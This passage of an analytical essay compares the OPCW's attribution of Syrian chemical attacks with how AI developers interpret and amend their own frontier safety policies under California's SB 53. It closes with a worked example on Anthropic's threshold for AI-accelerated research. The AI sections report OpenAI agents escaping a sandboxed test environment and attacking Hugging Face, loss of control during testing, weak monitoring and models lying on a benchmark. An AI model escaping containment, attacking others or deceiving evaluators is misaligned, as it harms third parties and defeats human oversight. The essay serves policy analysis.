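The Conference has the better case, but its weakest point is the word "perpetrators", because a perpetrator is someone who acted, while the origin of a bomb may be only a factory or an arsenal. The staff then had to interpret their own mandate, and they read "perpetrators" to include organisers and sponsors as well as the people who dropped the bombs. They noted that the Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish versions use words that suggest criminal guilt, whereas the Arabic refers to those who used the weapons. They decided to identify who was involved without finding anyone guilty, since only a court can convict.

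No court has ruled on the dispute. With the UN General Assembly's permission, the Conference or the Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but neither has. The majority's reading took effect because the Secretariat hired investigators and paid for them from the members' budget.

### How the investigators reach a name

The Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It started from the 39 incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons, and removed the six that the joint mechanism had already attributed. It then shortlisted nine of the remaining 33, favouring those with many casualties and reliable evidence. It first investigated three attacks on Ltamenah, in Hama province, all within one week in March 2017.

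The OPCW's report on those attacks, published on 8 April 2020, describes the team's methods (OPCW, 2020). The team had the Fact-Finding Mission's files and access to the joint mechanism's archive. It interviewed 20 people, collected videos and satellite images, and commissioned work from laboratories, munitions experts and forensic institutes. Sixteen member states helped. The team could not compel anyone to cooperate, and Syria refused it entry despite a 2013 Security Council resolution that required immediate access. The team wrote that it drew no conclusion from the refusal.

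Physical evidence needs a chain of custody, a record of who held each item from the moment it was collected. The team could vouch for that record only after an item reached the OPCW, and relied on other people for the earlier part. In its paper *OPCW Investigations into Incidents of the Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020), Russia pointed out that metal fragments from the crater of 24 March 2017 reached the investigators on 19 February 2018, almost eleven months later. They came from the White Helmets, a rescue organisation that worked in opposition areas. Russia argued that nobody could be sure the fragments had ever been in Ltamenah.

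Careful laboratory work afterward cannot make up for a gap like that, so the team checked whether independent kinds of evidence agreed. Munitions experts compared the fragments with a Syrian aerial bomb, the M4000. Chemists compared the sarin with what was known of Syria's production method, and the investigators checked both against flight information and witness accounts.

They also worked through four competing scenarios:

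- Someone brought a chemical weapon to the site and used it there.
- An aircraft dropped it.
- Someone launched or spread it in another way.
- A conventional weapon hit the site, or someone planted one, and somebody added chemicals later to frame the other side.

For each, the team considered whether the order had come down a chain of command or a rogue unit had acted alone. Syria and Russia pressed the fourth scenario. Under the Convention, staging an attack with real chemicals is itself a use of chemical weapons, so the team would have had to name whoever staged it. It received the names of people who had supposedly done this, but found nothing connecting them to the attacks on Ltamenah.

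### What "reasonable grounds" means

Each of the team's conclusions begins with "there are reasonable grounds to believe". The team considers this standard met when it has enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for "an ordinarily prudent person" to reasonably believe that someone was involved. UN inquiries into Darfur, Myanmar and North Korea used much the same test.

The report describes this standard as consistent with those in criminal prosecutions, but its examples come from the early stages of a case. The International Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant on reasonable grounds, but it needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. An officer whom the team identifies could therefore be arrested on this standard but not convicted. The standard is also usually considered lower than the balance of probabilities, which Carlson proposed for the IAEA's Board.

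Russia argued that the phrase proved the investigators "were unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion". This misreads a conventional formula, which sets the minimum for a finding and does not describe how sure the investigators were. The team called its conclusions on Ltamenah the only ones it could reasonably reach from the information as a whole, which sounds much closer to a criminal standard of proof. But Russia had identified a real weakness, because the team used the same phrase for stronger and weaker findings. For the chlorine attack on Ltamenah's hospital, the team admitted that no single chemical trace proves the use of chlorine. The joint mechanism had at least graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient.

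Russia's more detailed objections vary in quality. One was that the Fact-Finding Mission's witness had described a smaller crater than the one the team measured on video, which is not surprising because the witness was relying on memory. Another was that four blood and hair samples from the attack of 30 March showed no sign of sarin. That could be serious, depending on how soon after the attack the samples were taken, because the markers in blood fade within weeks.

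The complaint about sources is accurate. Russia listed the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documented the Assad government's abuses, among the partisan groups the team had relied on. The group's *SNHR Welcomes the Outcome of the Fifth Report* (2026) confirms that the team used it, calling it a primary source for all the team's reports. But a source with a grievance can still be right, and people who live under the bombs are the most likely to have seen them. Relying on such sources did mean that the findings needed to be checked with better access, which became possible when the Assad government fell in December 2024.

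The team was then investigating an attack on Kafr Zeita, where a yellow cylinder had struck a cave system near a hospital in October 2016. The new authorities gave the team unrestricted access to the country and documents from the period. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) drew on 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files, and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 named people. The team looked for concrete information to support the old government's version and found none. The new government has reasons to want its predecessor blamed, so this is an imperfect test, but the evidence the team gathered with access did not contradict the pattern it had described from outside the country.

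| Report | Incident | Date of attack | Agent | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah | 24 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah hospital | 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah | 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian air force |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma | 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
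| 22 February 2024 | Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | ISIL |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The team has had more trouble naming individuals. In 2020 it wrote that attacks like those on Ltamenah happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish who gave the orders. The Kafr Zeita report identifies the Tiger Forces as the unit in control of the helicopter, and it also identifies the unit's commander. The public version blacks out the commander's name and the name of the former president who fled the country on 8 December 2024.

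### The dispute over Douma

OPCW inspectors publicly challenged their own organisation over the attack on Douma, just outside Damascus. The Syrian government was about to retake the town when dozens of people died in an apartment building. Investigators found one yellow gas cylinder on its roof and another on a bed in a second building. In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission, which still had no mandate to say who was responsible, concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

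Two inspectors disagreed with how the mission had reached that conclusion. Ian Henderson argued in an engineering assessment, leaked in May 2019, that the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would mean the attack was staged. Brendan Whelan, who had helped draft an earlier report, objected that his superiors had left out doubts about chlorine. TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, which takes the dissenters' side, reports that OPCW staff visited toxicologists in Germany in June 2018, who ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The final report's timeline of the mission omits that visit. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, supported the dissenters' demand for a hearing.

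The OPCW responded by investigating the leak. In February 2020, its investigators reported that Henderson had not belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission, which he disputes, and that Whelan had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. Director-General Fernando Arias said that the two men were not whistleblowers and that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. These points affect how much weight the two men's opinions deserve, but they do not address what the toxicologists said.

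The Investigation and Identification Team then re-examined Douma, including the possibility of staging, and obtained new analyses of how the cylinders had landed. In 2023 it concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* gives the death toll as 43. The team had also consulted another toxicologist and found the symptoms "overall" consistent with chlorine. TRANSCEND Media Service objects that this expert is unidentified, and that the OPCW has never rebutted the first opinion or explained its omission.

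The evidence as a whole supports the attribution much more strongly than the staging theory, which has to explain the cylinders, the chemistry and the bodies together. But the dissenters were right that the OPCW should have disclosed the German consultation. It could have published the toxicologists' view in 2019, along with its reasons for reaching a different conclusion. Instead it defended the omission for years, and governments that wanted to dismiss all its work on Syria could quote the OPCW's own inspectors.

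### From a name to a penalty

The team insists that it makes only factual findings and has no authority to declare a state in breach. Separating fact-finding from judgments of compliance works reasonably well at the IAEA, where the Board has to judge how serious a lapse in a state's nuclear accounts is. The separation leaves the OPCW's political organs less to decide after a chemical attack, because the Convention bans every use of chemical weapons. Once the staff have named a member state's air force as the attacker, a finding of non-compliance largely follows.

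The Executive Council drew that conclusion in July 2020, reasoning that a state which drops sarin bombs cannot have declared and destroyed all its weapons. Abdulghany traces what came next in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. He heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, so he is not a neutral observer, but the sequence of decisions is on record. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration, but Syria did none of this.

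In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. The Oman Observer reports 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran were among those opposed. According to Newsday, it was the first time the OPCW had punished a member this way. Syria kept its membership and all its obligations, and could still attend meetings. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the measure "largely symbolic", which seems fair. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) announced collective measures that also restricted transfers of chemicals to Syria.

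The UN was no more forceful. António Guterres's *Letter dated 15 April 2020 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2020) forwarded the first report to the Security Council, where Russia could veto any sanctions.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could get its rights back only after the Director-General confirmed that it had completed everything the Council had asked for. The government that took over after Assad fell was cooperating but could not finish quickly, because it had inherited a secret programme without a full inventory. In November 2025, the Conference let the Council decide on reinstatement based on "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025).

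The Council restored the rights on 9 July 2026. DW reports that 67 states sponsored the decision and that it passed by consensus. Ten days earlier, by Abdulghany's count, 19 of the 26 questions the Secretariat had raised about Syria's declaration were still open, so the members had set a condition and then waived it. This was sensible, since punishing the new government for its predecessor's secrets would have discouraged it from revealing them. But a government that loses its rights in future will remember the case, despite what the Conference wrote about precedent.

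### Did it change anything?

The dates in the table suggest that exposure did little to deter further attacks. The joint mechanism first blamed Syrian forces on 24 August 2016. The attack on Kafr Zeita came 38 days later, and the attacks on Ltamenah, Khan Shaykhun, Saraqib and Douma followed over the next eighteen months.

All the attacks that the Investigation and Identification Team has attributed took place by April 2018, but the Secretariat is still investigating an alleged attack at Tallet al-Kbayneh in May 2019, so the date of the last attack is uncertain. The power to attribute, granted in June 2018, may have deterred further attacks, but other explanations are at least as good. The United States, Britain and France had fired missiles at Syrian facilities a week after the Douma attack, before the inspectors reached the site, and by the summer the Syrian government had retaken most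 of the areas it had been gassing. The team did not name a perpetrator until 2020. The Syrian government then called the accusations false, in a statement quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow, Damascus Reject OPCW Accusations on Chemical Weapons Attacks*, and continued to refuse to cooperate until it fell.

Attribution has been much more useful as a record. For years the Secretariat had maintained that Syria's declaration was incomplete, so when inspectors got in, they had a list of questions and knew which sites and people to ask about. By March 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), they had visited eight undeclared locations, and former weapons experts had confirmed that the old government had hidden part of its programme. In June Syria amended its declaration to add facilities and munitions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities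 for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) quotes the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, as saying that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014. Inspectors gained access because the government changed, not because of the record, but without the record they would have started their search with almost nothing.

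The Secretariat also preserves evidence for a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors, and it has asked Damascus for military logs and flight records that might show more of the chain of command. The OPCW cannot punish the officers involved. Prosecutors would have to prove each case again in a criminal court, beyond reasonable doubt, and defence lawyers would ask where the fragments from Ltamenah had been for eleven months.

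## How AI developers interpret their own commitments

An AI developer can rewrite its own frontier safety policy, whereas Syria could not rewrite the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it could keep the OPCW's investigators out. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own policy, but the first disputes under that law show how much discretion the developers have left themselves.

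### Who applies the policy inside the company

Most frontier safety policies commit developers to certain precautions once a model reaches a capability threshold. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve address accountability and policy updates.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sorts models into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little more than a search engine does, or gives minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training. A Tier 3 model can help an expert create a dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. Test scores inform the choice of tier but don't settle it, because under the framework the choice also "reflects a holistic judgment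 based on the totality of available evidence", so it matters who makes that judgement.

For that, the framework refers readers to an appendix of an older OpenAI policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses the model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, gave the final decision to the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft's February 2025 policy leaves the release decision to executive officers or their delegates.

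The people who interpret a commitment also control exceptions to it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no exceptions clause, but its Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. In each case the company itself judges whether the rival's conduct qualifies. Microsoft's executives can be lenient simply by approving a release.

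Amending a commitment usually involves more people than interpreting it. Seven officials or groups at OpenAI may propose a change to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", but the framework does not specify whose approval they need. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was clearer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before the company adopts them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the industry's policies generally unclear about who makes the final decision or has a veto.

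### Changing the words or changing their meaning

A company that wants to release a model its policy seems to forbid can argue that the policy doesn't forbid the release, or it can amend the policy. A company with the power to amend can therefore release the model even if it loses the argument about what the policy means.

Anthropic's experience shows how rewriting a commitment and reinterpreting it can substitute for each other. Its old policy required a pause if a model crossed certain thresholds before the safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety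 commitments*, Gallagher treats this as proof that companies abandon voluntary promises when they become burdensome. She writes as a critic, for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises. But even on her account, Anthropic changed its text openly, so readers can compare the two versions, whereas a strained reading of the old text would have been much harder to detect.

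OpenAI rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had stated this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on proxy tests and its own experts.

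OpenAI thus supplied the meaning of the commitment, the test for meeting it and the result. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. Canon law's limit on retroactive interpretations would have prevented OpenAI from applying its clarification to this model, but no such rule binds a company. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

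Some disputes depend on a fact that only the developer knows. Google's policy calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where its Gemini 3 Pro model had scored 31.1 per cent. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. If she is right, the dispute was about which model Deep Think used, and interpreting the word "material" could not have settled it.

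### California's rule

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a policy on catastrophic risks, roughly those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the developer must also keep the policy current. The statute lists the subjects the policy must cover, such as thresholds, but the developer chooses what to promise about each. It may change the policy if it publishes the new text with a justification within 30 days.

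The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A watchdog such as the Midas Project can publish its reading of a policy but cannot sue under this law to enforce that reading.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says that SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not break it. The law also encourages companies to draft their plans cautiously, since they can be fined for breaking any precise promise they make. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect, in order to satisfy it. She says the framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding precautions to them, while the more detailed Responsible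 Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

The policy analyst Dean Ball says the law's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. His reasoning applies to thresholds, which even the developers are still working out. It is less clear why a company's binding document should be less detailed than the voluntary one it already considers workable.

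### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI also has two documents: the Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated as its policy under SB 53, and the Preparedness Framework, which continues alongside it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's charge that OpenAI then ignored the new document at least three times. The Midas Project reads that document as committing OpenAI to give each model a risk tier in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards, which are safety reports released with each model, gave no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

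OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI had used the same phrase in May, when it announced the new document, so this defence predates the complaint.

The factual question, one of five that make up such a dispute, is only partly settled. Anyone can check that the cards contain no tiers, but it is less clear whether OpenAI's staff assigned tiers without publishing them or never assigned them at all. Never assigning them would be the more serious lapse.

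The Midas Project can support its reading with an unhedged sentence from OpenAI's framework. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". It adds that the results go into a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires, and that it also publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports. A reader of those passages would expect to learn which tier a model is in.

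OpenAI can cite the framework's statement that the company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and "details" need not include the tier itself. For harmful manipulation, the framework defines no tiers and calls the approach exploratory, so this part of the complaint has little support in the text.

OpenAI also has a good answer on weapons and cyber offence, where it left out the tier label but still published the information. Tiers 2 and 3 for biological and chemical threats repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of "high" and "critical" almost word for word, and the cyber tiers follow the same pattern. OpenAI published ratings under that older framework, including "critical" for Astra's cyber abilities, so anyone with both documents can work out that this rating corresponds to Tier 3.

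No such translation exists for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework's tracked categories, as METR lists them, are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The new framework's loss-of-control tiers also cover other abilities, such as evading the systems that monitor a model. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but that describes how firm the definitions are, not whether the company will do the assessment. Another passage says that the company currently estimates the probability and severity of this risk. OpenAI also could not easily argue that a tier was not "appropriate" for Astra, because in July its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, but that is a separate issue from loss of control.

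OpenAI probably breached its commitment on loss of control, unless it assigned a tier and can show that it published the substance somewhere else. On the other categories, the Midas Project has at most a technical case.

OpenAI's main defence also creates a legal risk. If OpenAI complies with the binding document by following the Preparedness Framework, a breach of the framework may also be a breach of the binding document. The text supports that argument, since it says that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". Lawyers for the state could use the argument to claim that SB 53 covers the more demanding promises in the February dispute.

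The framework makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law, but it does not name anyone to assign tiers. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what constitutes a violation. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier did. Gallagher cites a $730 billion valuation for OpenAI, so either penalty would matter mainly as an official statement that the company had broken its commitments.

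### What the attorney general did

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI mainly over the July attack. At the end of September, his office served a subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the attack. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions the industry's compliance with state law only as something the office monitors more broadly. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed.

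California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The cover page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

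The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its assurances about secure testing misled customers and the public. In a case about misleading statements, a California court asks what the audience was likely to believe. A company's private understanding of "sandbox" or "monitoring" therefore counts for much less in court than when the company applies its own policy. The state may have found a way to avoid relying on OpenAI's interpretation of its own commitments, regardless of how carefully OpenAI drafted its framework.

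An outside body interpreting a commitment still needs the facts. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even an official with legal power to demand documents was still arguing about access four months after the attack.

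OpenAI also negotiated a safety commitment with the California Attorney General's Office, in talks over the company's change of corporate structure that ended in October 2025. In the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The phrase is vaguer than anything in the framework, but because OpenAI made the concession to the office, the office presumably has a say in what it means and in any change to it.

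### What outside graders can measure

Researchers have tried to judge the policies without waiting for a regulator. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of policy and criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

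These scores are low partly because the criteria are strict. The criteria build on a framework that SaferAI's own researchers proposed, and the authors accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more useful figure is 51 per cent, which a hypothetical company would score if it adopted all the best practices found among the twelve. At least one competitor has already committed to each of those practices, so the others cannot call them impossible. The gap was widest in governance, where the hypothetical company would score 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

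The grades also show why disputes like the one over OpenAI's tiers are so common. Most policies qualify their most important actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept such a vague promise.

Other reviewers look at changes over time. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July on a third-party review which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of commitments and their scores, and also found that some had become weaker or less specific. They warned that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.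 For example, if a company dropped a test because a better one existed, the new text would still look weaker.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a score for a text is weak evidence of conduct. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and could not check whether anyone followed it. For example, OpenAI's framework stated in May that model execution was "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models ran in a closed environment with limited outgoing connections. It also promised internal monitoring for anomalous activity. A grader would rightly give credit for both. In July the agents got out of that environment, and according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

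The sandbox and the monitoring may both have existed, as the framework said, and failed. "Monitoring" can also mean less than readers assume. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. Someone would have to see the logs and talk to the staff to find out what "monitoring" meant at OpenAI in July.

### Drafting to prevent the next dispute

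Better drafting could have prevented much of the argument over the tiers. A policy should identify who decides that a threshold is met, at least by job title. The phrase "OpenAI estimates" doesn't identify anyone to question when an estimate is missing. If the head of preparedness had been required to sign each tier, that person would have been responsible for any missing estimate.

The trigger should be something that two people can measure independently with the same result. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR offers as an illustration, not a recommendation, sets its cyber threshold at a model that can solve half the time problems that take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI's Tier 2 instead uses the phrase "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

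Numerical limits have problems too, as xAI's policy shows. It barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49 per cent. So a policy with a numerical limit also needs to state which models it covers and include a margin wide enough that a company gains little by scoring just under the limit.

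The policy needs dated versions and a rule for which version governs each model. The simplest rule is that the version in force when testing begins applies until release. The company could then amend the policy as often as it liked, but not to help a model already under assessment pass. In its framework, OpenAI promises to log material changes publicly within 30 days of an update. The log records how the policy has changed, but the 30-day window leaves enough time to change a rule, release a model and explain afterwards.

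A duty to give reasons matters most where the policy allows discretion. OpenAI already commits to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If it had also been required to publish a one-sentence reason whenever it found a tier not "appropriate and practicable", the Midas Project could have disputed the reason instead of guessing at it. Where the full reason would help an attacker, the company could publish a summary.

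A policy should have rules for both uncertain evidence and unclear wording. When the evidence is uncertain, the company can assume that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has done this in the past "out of an abundance of caution", but it does not promise to do it again. When the wording is unclear, a policy could borrow the contract-law rule that courts read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Under that rule, GPT-5.3-Codex would have needed the extra safeguards, because OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. Both rules will sometimes hold back a harmless model, which hurts the company more if its competitors have no such rule.

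Applied to the disputed promise, these choices would produce something like this:

> Before any model covered by this policy is released, the head of preparedness assigns it separate tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The system card states each tier and the reasons for it. If the evidence cannot rule out a higher tier, the higher one applies. The version of this policy in force when testing began governs the release.

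The Midas Project could have checked all three releases against a clause like that in an afternoon. The attorney general could have too, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "where appropriate and practicable" as long as SB 53 lets them choose the wording.

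## A worked example: has Anthropic crossed its threshold for faster AI research?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a numerical threshold, while OpenAI's policy uses phrases like "substantial capability uplift". Under the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI has helped to double the pace at which its models improve. The worry is that AI systems could speed up the building of their successors until people can no longer follow or control the process. Between August and November, Anthropic, its outside reviewers and a well-placed reader of their work gave different answers about whether the company had reached the threshold.

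### What counts as doubling

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the wording. Anthropic can reach the threshold with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it does not think it is close to having. It can also reach it through a doubling, meaning as much progress in a year as "one would see in two years at baseline". This second route has several conditions:

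- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling.
- The new pace must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

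Doubling the rate of AI progress is much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to explain why. A company's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because its researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, researchers have to find better methods roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so the company needs four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that the company needs about ten times as much labour.

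By early July, a reader who confused the two measures would have concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the code was as good as before, and in all his models coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, but even if he was right, a bit more than double is far short of Cotra's factor of ten.

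### Seven answers in four months

Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and METR read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator, an early sign of where progress is heading, implied a factor of 1.97.

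METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the following months and draws on internal data, much of which Anthropic did not let METR publish. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before.

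Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She compared the published text with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

| Date | Source | What it describes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public report | Mid-July | Below 2 |
| August | Anthropic, private report | Mid-July | Just below 2, plausibly above |
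| 2 November | Anthropic, share prospectus | Early November | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, review | Mid-July | Plausibly crossed |
| 6 November | Cotra | The year to October | Crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model alone | Not met, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, amended prospectus | Expected future models and overall progress | Met |

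Some of these answers are compatible. Anthropic could have been below 2 in July and above it in October, and a single model can fall short of the threshold while the company's research as a whole meets it. The answers conflict on how to describe the situation in July and on whether the company had already crossed the threshold when it told investors that it "may imminently" do so.

### Disagreements about the meaning

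The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's baseline as March 2024 to October 2025, about nineteen months. Cotra describes the same finding as a comparison with the previous twelve months. The policy's baseline is the fastest "extended" period without significant help from AI, so someone has to decide how long a period must last to count as extended.

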